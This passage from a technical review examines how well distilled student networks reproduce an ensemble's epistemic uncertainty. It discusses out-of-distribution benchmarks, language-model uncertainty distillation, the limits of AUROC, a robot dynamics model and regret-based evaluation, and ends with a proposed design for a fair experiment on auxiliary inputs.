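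| Evidential Deep Learning | 1 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Posterior Network | 1 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The two evidential models scored below the ordinary network on both kinds of OOD data, and the Posterior Network was close to chance. Its 16 features may have been too few to separate 1,000 classes. Hofman and colleagues generally used settings from the original papers, so more tuning might help. Still, these results don't support the claim that evidential training makes OOD data unnecessary.

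DDU no longer matched the ensemble. It was slightly better than the ordinary network on images far from the training data but almost ten points worse on images near it. Similar objects probably have similar features, which makes them hard to separate by density alone.

The best credal methods each use ten networks. The credal wrapper applies the measure described above to the ensemble in the table. Efficient credal prediction, which builds its ranges around a single network, did much worse. The credal representation therefore doesn't remove the need for several networks. The benchmark includes no distilled students, so it doesn't show whether one network can learn the ranges at this scale.

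The Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights around one trained solution, did as well as the ensemble and needs no teacher or auxiliary inputs. The ensemble may have been unusually weak, since all ten members started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only because of randomness in further training. It beat the ordinary network by 0.6 points on near-OOD images and 4.1 on far-OOD images, so even a student that copied this teacher perfectly would have gained little on the near-OOD images.

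## Distilled uncertainty in language models

Running a model ten times is less practical for a language model with several billion weights than for an image classifier, because a single pass is already slow. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, give a further reason for wanting a one-pass estimate. Language models often work as agents, which chain many calls to complete a task, and one unreliable output early on can ruin the later steps. Drawing dozens of answers at every step to check its certainty would make an agent very slow.

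Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, compared how long their teacher and student models took to classify text. The teacher took 4,336 seconds on a set of Amazon product reviews, and the student took 252. Across four datasets, the student was 11 to 36 times as fast.

### What plays the teacher

Training several large language models usually costs too much, so most of these teachers are variations of one model. Nemani and colleagues tried two kinds. The first gives the model each text with about 10 to 20 differently worded instructions and takes a weighted average of its predictions. The second starts from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a learned correction $BA$, where $A$ and $B$ have far fewer entries than $W$. It then samples corrections from a Laplace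 approximation around the learned one, and each sample gives one ensemble member.

*Dist²ill* (Zhao, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) also samples LoRA corrections when the model chooses among fixed answers. For open-ended mathematics, it samples several chains of reasoning from one model and counts the final answers. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) adds low-rank random noise to a model with eight billion weights and uses three noisy copies. Phillips and colleagues sample 32 answers to each question. *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a single fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, rather than an ensemble.

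Variation among sampled answers differs from disagreement between networks because all 32 answers come from the same weights. The mutual information between answer and network is therefore zero, however much the answers vary. Ambiguous questions also make the answers vary. Phillips and colleagues note that there is little consensus on how to split a language model's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

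Disagreement between networks is also incomplete. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the members' average loss $\bar L$ above the lowest achievable loss $E$ into two parts:

$$
\bar L - E = \big(\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}\big) + \big(L_{\text{pool}} - E\big),
$$

where $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of the members' combined prediction. The first part is zero when the members agree. The second comes largely from errors they share, which disagreement can't reveal. In one family of models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the first part by 31% and the second by 42%, so disagreement captures a growing share of the uncertainty in larger models.

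Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models which share most of their training before branching disagree much less than separately trained ones. They conclude that LoRA ensembles and other methods that vary one trained solution lose diversity. This probably applies to most of the teachers here, so training on auxiliary inputs would transfer less disagreement to the student.

| Method | Student's output | Training inputs | Unfamiliar test data |
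|---|---|---|---|
| Nemani and colleagues | Dirichlet, or one class distribution | Training texts | Other text datasets |
| Zhao and colleagues, fixed answers | One class distribution | Training questions; paraphrases on four datasets | Other exam subjects |
| Zhao and colleagues, open-ended | Three solutions with probabilities | Mathematics problems | Harder mathematics |
| Park, Yeom and colleagues | Next-word predictions from six small models | Teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems | None |
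| Kim and colleagues | One class distribution | Training texts | Texts from other domains |
| Phillips and colleagues | Distribution over the meanings of answers | Questions from one dataset | Questions from another |

None of these methods deliberately adds training inputs far from the data. The paraphrases are the closest thing to auxiliary inputs.

### From Amazon reviews to other texts

Nemani and colleagues trained their Dirichlet student with the usual likelihood loss, but set $\alpha_c = 1 + \ln(1+e^{z_c})$, which keeps every concentration above 1. For the OOD test, they trained the student only on Amazon reviews and the prompt ensemble's predictions for them. The table compares the student with the ensemble on other texts. AUROC is computed from epistemic uncertainty, and average uncertainties are in nats.

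| Unfamiliar texts | AUROC, teacher → student | Average epistemic, teacher → student | Average aleatoric, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 47 → 82 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.11 |
| YouTube comments | 89 → 90 | 0.08 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.57 |
| Yahoo questions | 92 → 95 | 0.13 → 0.08 | 0.40 → 2.07 |

The student's AUROC for ranking unfamiliar texts was at least as high as its teacher's on all three sets. But its epistemic uncertainty was less than half of the teacher's on YouTube comments and about 60% of the teacher's on Yahoo questions. Its total uncertainty was much larger, with most of it attributed to noise. The student's estimates therefore understated disagreement away from its training data, which the AUROC doesn't show.

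The Yahoo result also calls for caution because Yahoo questions have ten classes and Amazon reviews have two. The student's total uncertainty on Yahoo averaged 2.16 nats, but two classes allow at most 0.69. A nearly even prediction over ten classes would therefore have higher uncertainty than any prediction on an Amazon review, even if the Yahoo text were familiar.

Nemani and colleagues attribute the student's better ranking to side effects of early stopping and of the Dirichlet's structure. Another possible factor is that the prompt ensemble never trained on Amazon reviews, apart from a small labelled set used to weight the prompts. Amazon reviews may be no more familiar to it than film reviews, which would explain an AUROC near 50. The student learned from 10,000 of them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the student with ordinary softmax outputs learned from the same reviews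 and scored only 45 on film reviews, using total uncertainty. (It stopped after one pass through the data, whereas the Dirichlet student took almost four.)

A separate test with the sampled-weight teacher added a penalty that pulled the student's output towards a flat Dirichlet. The penalty applied to the training texts themselves, whereas Prior Networks apply it to auxiliary inputs. Calibration error rose from 1.0 to 5.3 percentage points on Amazon reviews and from 1.2 to 15.7 on Yahoo questions.

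### Paraphrased questions

When the answers are fixed, Zhao and colleagues use mean distillation, with a teacher that averages over 100 weight samples. Shrinking one dataset made the student's calibration worse, so they doubled the size of four small datasets by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question. For each paraphrase, the student learned only from the teacher's answer.

The labelling works as it did for the auxiliary images of 2019, but the paraphrased inputs stay close to the training data. Paraphrases can test whether the student follows the teacher when the wording changes and whether more teacher-labelled questions help, but not how the student behaves on subjects missing from the training set, such as college physics when the training questions cover school science.

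Zhao and colleagues did test such a change of subject, but with a student trained on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions that they had not paraphrased. On college chemistry, the student's calibration error was 13.7%, compared with 16.7% for the teacher and 32.5% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. On physics, the figures were 15.7%, 12.8% and 38.4%, in the same order. The student therefore kept most of the teacher's advantage without any auxiliary inputs, but largely by spreading its probability almost evenly across the four options. Its negative log-likelihood was 1.32 on chemistry and 1.34 on physics, close to the 1.39 it would have scored by giving each option 25%.

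For open-ended problems, the student writes three candidate solutions in one response, and a small added network assigns probabilities to their answers and to "others". The table gives calibration error in percent for a model with four billion weights. AIME problems are harder than those in MATH-500.

| | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Student, one response | 9.0 | 40.2 |
| Three separate samples | 9.6 | 43.5 |
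| 100 separate samples | 3.2 | 19.5 |

The student did about as well as three separate samples, the same number of solutions per problem that it learned from. On MATH-500, its responses were half as long as the three samples combined. It was badly calibrated on AIME, but so was its source of supervision, so copying that source more closely would not have fixed this.

### Small draft models

Draft models are small networks that propose the next few words for a large model to check, which speeds up writing. Park, Yeom and colleagues use six of them to estimate the large model's epistemic uncertainty. Let $q_k$ be the prediction of draft $k$, $\bar q$ the average over the $K$ drafts, and $p_T$ the average over the noisy copies of the large model, which another distilled model approximates. The estimate is

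$$
\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p_T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar q) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p_T).
$$

The first term on the right measures disagreement among the drafts, and the second measures how far their average prediction is from the large model's. If two drafts predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) while $p_T$ is (0.6, 0.4), the terms are 0.03 and 0.09 nats. The estimate can therefore be high even when the noisy copies agree perfectly. This is an error, but it may be useful on unfamiliar text, where small drafts would probably differ more from the large model.

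The experiments can't show whether this happens, because training and testing both used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The root-mean-square error of the uncertainty estimate was 0.327 with untrained drafts, 0.317 when every draft trained on all the data from different starting weights, and 0.204 when each draft trained on a different part of the data. These errors were measured against the disagreement among only three noisy copies.

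The better estimate didn't improve the detection of wrong solutions, with an AUROC of 78.4 against 78.5 for the untrained drafts. This version also saved no computation. Running six drafts of three billion weights each, plus one pass of the large model, requires processing 26 billion weights per word, compared with 24 billion for the three noisy copies. Using drafts of one billion weights each cut the total to 14 billion but raised the error to 0.444.

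### Students tested on another dataset

Kim and colleagues worry that an overconfident teacher gives its student little information beyond the labels. They reward their BERT teacher for spreading its probability across classes on examples that are hard for it. If the teacher's top class is still wrong, they move part of that class's probability to the true class. With their settings, a prediction of 0.8 for the wrong class and 0.1 for the right one becomes 0.4 and 0.5. This correction needs a true label, so it would not work on auxiliary texts that belong to none of the classes.

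The student model learned to sort customers' banking questions into 77 classes, and was then tested on telling these questions from texts in other domains, none of which it had trained on. Its AUROC was 94.5 on CLINC150 (requests in 150 classes) and 96.8 on MASSIVE (60 classes), compared with 93.9 and 95.8 for the best competing distillation method. The gain is modest, and because the student had only one teacher, the experiment doesn't measure disagreement between teachers.

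Phillips and colleagues compared student and teacher more directly on unfamiliar data. Their student is a small network that takes the language model's internal state at the end of a question as input and predicts how the meanings of sampled answers will be distributed. When the distribution is wide, the answer is likely to be wrong. They trained each student on either TriviaQA (general knowledge) or MMLU (academic subjects) and tested it on both. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over three language models.

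| Test questions | Teacher, 32 answers | Student trained on the same dataset | Student trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70.8 | 72.8 | 68.4 |
| MMLU | 64.8 | 64.1 | 58.8 |

The student roughly matched its teacher on familiar questions but trailed it by 2.4 and 6.0 points on the other dataset. Auxiliary inputs could help close this gap, but they would require sampling 32 answers to each extra question. Phillips and colleagues did not try training on a mixture.

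### What "far" could mean for text

The argument about ReLU networks along straight lines doesn't carry over directly to text, because a sentence can't be multiplied by a growing factor. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift in text, and *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives examples of both. A background shift changes features that don't determine the label, such as formality. This happens when a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews is tested on product reviews. In a semantic shift, the texts belong to new classes, as when a classifier trained on the five most common news categories receives articles from 36 others.

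The 2021 paper simulates texts as lists of 200 numbers, some representing meaning and the rest background, so the size of a background shift can be measured. Real texts have no such coordinates. A language model is also trained on two sets of data, so a YouTube comment that is far from the Amazon reviews used in fine-tuning may be close to the web pages used in pretraining.

The kind of shift can matter more than how strange a text looks. Ryabinin and colleagues tested their English–German translation student model on four kinds of unusual input, and the table gives the AUROC from epistemic uncertainty for each.

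| Input | Ensemble of ten | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| English with shuffled word pieces | 97.4 | 97.1 |
| Transcribed English speech | 73.7 | 78.5 |
| German | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| French | 73.6 | 60.1 |

The student nearly matched the ensemble on both kinds of English, including the shuffled sentences, but was more than 11 points worse on the other languages. Shuffled sentences would therefore have been a poor auxiliary input for this student, because it had almost nothing left to gain from them. Sentences in other languages look more promising.

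Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results suggest other candidates for the auxiliary set. Their ensembles' predictions disagreed more on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checkable proofs than on ordinary web text. Larger models' predictions disagreed less, even on these kinds of text, so an auxiliary set that is useful for one model may produce too little disagreement among larger ones.

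Texts far from the training data are also easy to produce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) prompts a language model to write them and trains detectors on the results, without collecting any real OOD texts. In distillation, the teacher could label such texts. But none of these language-model studies compares a student trained on distant auxiliary texts with one trained without them, so it is unknown whether the gains seen on CIFAR would carry over to language models.

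## What out-of-distribution detection scores do and do not show

Most of the evidence for auxiliary inputs consists of AUROC scores on OOD detection. AUROC does not measure the size of the uncertainty scores or how the OOD inputs rank among themselves. In the following example, two students have the same AUROC as their ensemble but copy its epistemic uncertainty (in nats) badly.

| Input | Ensemble | Student A | Student B |
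|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, easy | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Familiar, hard | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| OOD, near the data | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.60 |
| OOD, far from the data | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Student A's uncertainty estimates are all a tenth of the ensemble's, so it is less uncertain about the farthest input than the ensemble is about a hard but familiar one. Student B is off by a factor of two on both OOD inputs, and its uncertainty falls with distance while the ensemble's rises. Auxiliary inputs are meant to fix this failure. Even a histogram of Student B's scores would not reveal it, because the histogram would match the ensemble's exactly.

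The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of warnings that are correct does. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of OOD inputs and 10% of familiar ones. If one input in five is OOD, two thirds of the warnings are correct, but if one in a hundred is OOD, only about 7% are.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a test set in which one image in five shows a house number. The house numbers were concentrated among the images with the highest total uncertainty, but that group also included many ordinary images. They also point out that disagreement among $M$ members cannot exceed $\ln M$ nats, or about 1.6 for five members, so mild and extreme shifts may get similar values. An ensemble reaches this limit only when no two members give any probability to the same class, so members that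 wrongly agree are probably the more common problem.

### A robot model with the right order and the wrong size

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured order and size separately for a model that simulates a four-legged robot. The model predicts the robot's next state, a fiftieth of a second ahead, from its recent states and actions, and chains these predictions to cover longer periods. The released version has five output heads on one shared network. When a controller trains in the simulator, it is penalized where the heads disagree, to keep it away from states where the simulator is unreliable.

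The released model's disagreement ranked its errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and actual error over 100 steps, the simulation length the method uses. But the size of the disagreement was a poor estimate of the size of the error, and Singh trained new ensembles to test whether the shared network was the cause. The table compares five fully separate networks with five heads on a shared one. Coverage is the share of outcomes within one standard deviation of the prediction, using the members' disagreement as the standard deviation. A well-calibrated normal distribution has a coverage of 68% and an average error of 0.8 standard deviations.

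| Steps ahead | Error relative to spread, separate networks | Coverage, separate networks | Error relative to spread, shared network | Coverage, shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 50% | 2.1 | 36% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 15% | 10.5 | 8% |
| 368 | 5.1 | 15% | 13.0 | 6% |

Separate networks roughly halved the problem at 100 steps. These figures come from only four stretches of movement in two recordings that the networks had not trained on.

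Much of the shortfall at 100 steps comes from how the model chains its predictions. After each step, every member receives the members' average prediction as its next input, which keeps their predictions from drifting apart. When Singh let each separate network continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 15% to 60%, so the 15% is not typical of ensembles. But chaining can't explain the 50% coverage after a single step.

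A student that copied this ensemble perfectly would rank its errors well and understate their size just as badly. It might also be harder to repair. A student that outputs only a distribution at each step has no members that persist from one step to the next, so it can't continue each member's predictions separately. Hydra's heads do persist, and so do the simulated members of Park and colleagues, which would make them better suited to chained predictions. (Singh did not distil the ensemble, so this remains untested.)

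For the released model, the factor that restored 68% coverage was 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368, so multiplying the spread by one constant would not correct it at every horizon. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. This brought coverage close to 68%, but at 100 steps the range of two standard deviations contained only 84% of outcomes instead of 95%. On recordings that the model had not trained on, the factors passed only 72 of 180 checks.

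Distance from the training data could cause the same difficulty as the number of steps. A factor fitted on ordinary validation data may be too small for inputs further from the training data, and fitting a factor for those inputs requires their true outcomes. An ensemble's predictions on auxiliary inputs can't replace these outcomes, because a student trained on those predictions learns only the ensemble's estimate of its own error.

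### What disagreement leaves out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. One reason is that the members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same data. If $D$ is the training set and $\gamma$ stands for the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights, then the variance of a prediction $\hat y$ splits into

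$$
\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}(\hat y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat y\mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat y\mid D]\big).
$$

An ensemble estimates the variance inside the first term for its one training set. It does not estimate the second term, which measures how much the prediction would change with a different sample of data. Suppose two networks trained on one dataset predict 2.0 and 2.2, while two trained on another dataset of the same size predict 3.0 and 3.2. The total variance is 0.26, but an ensemble trained on either dataset would give 0.01.

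To measure both terms, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from a known noisy curve and trained ten networks on each. Following Jürgens and colleagues, they used the spread of all 200 networks' predictions as a reference distribution. Every method they tried understated this spread, including an ensemble of ten networks and ensembles whose members train on resampled data. Bootstrap-Distill's teacher, which trains its members on random subsets, may therefore also understate the effect of the data.

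Their other argument concerns errors that all the networks share. On the left of the curve, the function oscillates quickly and there is almost no noise. The networks smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way, so their predictions were similar but wrong. Each network also learned to predict the noise level, and its estimate included its own errors. The ensemble therefore underestimated epistemic uncertainty in this region and overestimated aleatoric uncertainty.

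Like any measure of disagreement, the reference distribution can't detect such shared errors, because its networks all have the same tendency. The size of these errors on photographs is an open question, because these demonstrations use regression, mainly with a single input variable. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for shared errors on held-out data. On that view, a distilled student that matches the ensemble more closely would only get closer to a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty.

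### Testing against avoidable error

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing uncertainty with regret, the part of a model's expected error that a perfect predictor would avoid. If $p$ is the true distribution of labels for an input and $q$ is the model's prediction, the regret under the logarithmic loss is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. When people split 80 to 20 between "cat" and "dog" and the model predicts 95 to 5, the regret is 0.14 nats. When people split evenly and the model predicts an even split, the regret is zero, even though the label is maximally uncertain.

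Ordinary datasets have one label per image, which isn't enough to determine $p$. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used datasets with several human labels per image, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 for each CIFAR-10 test image. They removed the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty first and averaged the regret of the remaining images over all removal rates. On their normalised scale, a score of 0 means the best possible removal order and 1 means a random order.

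The table shows four of the 14 methods compared, with ranks in brackets. The Brier loss replaces the KL divergence with the squared distance between $p$ and $q$. SWAG samples sets of weights near a single trained solution.

| Method | AUROC, near OOD | Regret score, logarithmic loss | Regret score, Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 90.2 (1st) | 0.48 (8th) | 0.16 (4th) |
| DDU | 89.9 (2nd) | 0.44 (5th) | 0.17 (5th) |
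| Evidential network | 86.1 (5th) | 0.15 (1st) | 0.26 (13th) |
| SWAG | 82.2 (11th) | 0.25 (2nd) | 0.15 (1st) |

Across all 14 methods, the rank correlation between near-OOD detection and regret under the logarithmic loss was only 0.18. Chance doesn't explain this, because the regret rankings from two repetitions of the experiment correlated at 0.93. The correlation between detection and regret was higher, at 0.64, on a dataset of faces with estimated ages.

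Paplhám and colleagues explain the disagreement by working out the ideal score for each task. For OOD detection it is $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, the density of the OOD inputs divided by that of the familiar ones. This ratio doesn't depend on labels, predictions or the amount of training data, whereas regret should shrink as data accumulate.

The ideal score for abstaining from uncertain predictions is also different, and it depends on the goal. To reduce total error on the remaining inputs, a model should abstain where the sum of aleatoric uncertainty $A$ and regret $E$ is highest, but to reduce avoidable error, it should use $E$ alone. Paplhám and colleagues prove that when a model must limit both kinds of error, the best rule is to abstain when $(1-\lambda)A+\lambda E$ exceeds a threshold, with $\lambda$ between ½ and 1. On CIFAR-10H, the methods ranked almost identically on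 the two goals, with a correlation of 0.96, because the images with the most total error also had the most regret.

The regret test has two limits as a test of auxiliary inputs. First, it depends only on how a method orders its errors. The evidential network ordered its errors best under the logarithmic loss, yet its actual regret, averaged over removal rates, was the highest of all 14 methods. Second, the test uses familiar images, whereas auxiliary inputs are meant to help with unfamiliar ones. A photograph that belongs to none of the classes has no true label distribution, so its regret is undefined.

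### The case for OOD detection as a proxy

Hofman and colleagues defend OOD detection by arguing that inputs from a distribution the model has never seen are the prototypical case of ignorance, so good estimates of epistemic uncertainty should be systematically higher on them. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) likewise treats strong detection as a sign that a method represents epistemic uncertainty well.

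*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) rejects out-of-distribution detection as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty in its own experiments. Detection concerns whether an input came from the training distribution, while epistemic uncertainty concerns the input's label, and an unfamiliar input need not have an uncertain label. For instance, a network may correctly classify digits in an unfamiliar typeface. The paper also cites an argument by Li and colleagues that uncertainty-based detectors make errors that even training on outliers cannot remove.

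This objection is strong against using the AUROC as a general measure of epistemic uncertainty, but weaker against using it to evaluate distillation. A distilled student should preserve its ensemble's uncertainty on inputs far from the training data, and OOD images are at least examples of such inputs. If the student detects them much less well than the ensemble, it has probably lost some of that uncertainty. An equal or higher score is less informative, because a student can get one even when its uncertainty estimates are the wrong size, or by recognising where the images came from, as the Prior Network that scored 100% probably did.

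A user who only wants to detect OOD inputs may not need distillation. Valdenegro-Toro describes a simpler method, which adds one output to a network and trains that output to separate OOD inputs from familiar ones. One could train this output directly on auxiliary inputs, though it might fail on OOD inputs unlike them.

### Uses that need only an order

Sending the most uncertain 5% of cases to a person requires only that the scores rank the cases correctly. The same is true of setting an alarm threshold that 5% of held-out familiar inputs exceed, because the threshold adjusts to the scale of the scores.

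Choosing which data to label also requires only a ranking of the inputs, but the best ranking may differ from the ranking by regret. The best input to label is the one whose label would most improve the model's performance across all inputs after retraining. Paplhám and colleagues found that labelling the images with the highest true regret generally did about as well as choosing at random, or worse, on a collection of image datasets including microscopy and plankton.

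A safety margin depends on the size of the uncertainty estimate. Suppose a robot stays two standard deviations away from a wall and its model reports a standard deviation of 1 cm, giving a margin of 2 cm. If the average error is 5.2 times the reported value, as for the separate networks at 100 steps, it is 5.2 cm and the margin is far too small. An estimate that is too high, like the Dirichlet students' on unfamiliar photographs, would make the robot too cautious.

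The size of the epistemic estimate also matters when a system adds it to aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose one input has 0.3 nats of aleatoric and 0.1 nats of epistemic uncertainty, while another has 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 0.4 and 0.6, so the second input is more uncertain overall. If a student understates the epistemic part tenfold, the totals become 0.31 and 0.15, and the order reverses.

### A fair test of auxiliary inputs

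A fair distillation experiment would compare three students of the same ensemble: one trained without extra inputs, one with auxiliary inputs, and one with an equal number of new images from the original source. The third student would show whether extra images help even when they come from the original source. Repeating the comparison with several ensembles would show how much the result depends on the teacher. None of the experiments above includes all of these elements.

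The test outliers should differ from the auxiliary inputs in content and origin, as scanned pages differ from small photographs of objects. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) explains that several kinds of outlier are necessary because new classes, changed conditions and artificial distortions differ from the training data in different ways. An AUROC therefore depends on the kind of shift as well as the quality of the uncertainty measure.

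Familiar content from the same source as the outliers would be a useful control. In Paplhám and colleagues' age-estimation task, the outliers were web images of drawings, dolls and animals. A simple classifier separated them from the original face photographs with an AUROC of 98. It also separated ordinary face photographs in the same web collection from the originals with an AUROC of 94, so much of the difference lay in the source of the images. A student that flags these ordinary faces as readily as the true outliers has learned to recognise the source.

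The test should also report the average uncertainty of the ensemble and of every student at each distance from the training data. Distance is easy to measure when there are only a few input variables. For images, distortion strength is probably a safer measure than distance in a network's features, since the network may map unfamiliar images to familiar features. If auxiliary inputs only move the failure farther from the training data, the uncertainty of the student trained on them should stay close to the ensemble's as far as those inputs reach and diverge beyond that.

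The test should compare student and ensemble on each input, because errors can still cancel in an average. In the example at the start of this section, Student B's errors average zero, but their average absolute size is 0.15 nats, compared with 0.23 for Student A. The rank correlation with the ensemble, computed on the OOD inputs alone, is +1 for Student A and −1 for Student B, a reversal that the AUROC did not show. Tran and colleagues measured the absolute gap between student and ensemble when they compared Hydra with the Dirichlet student, but neither student had auxiliary inputs.

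The ensemble also needs checking against true outcomes wherever they are available, such as on distorted images of known classes or on an artificial curve, because a student model could score perfectly by matching an ensemble that is confidently wrong.
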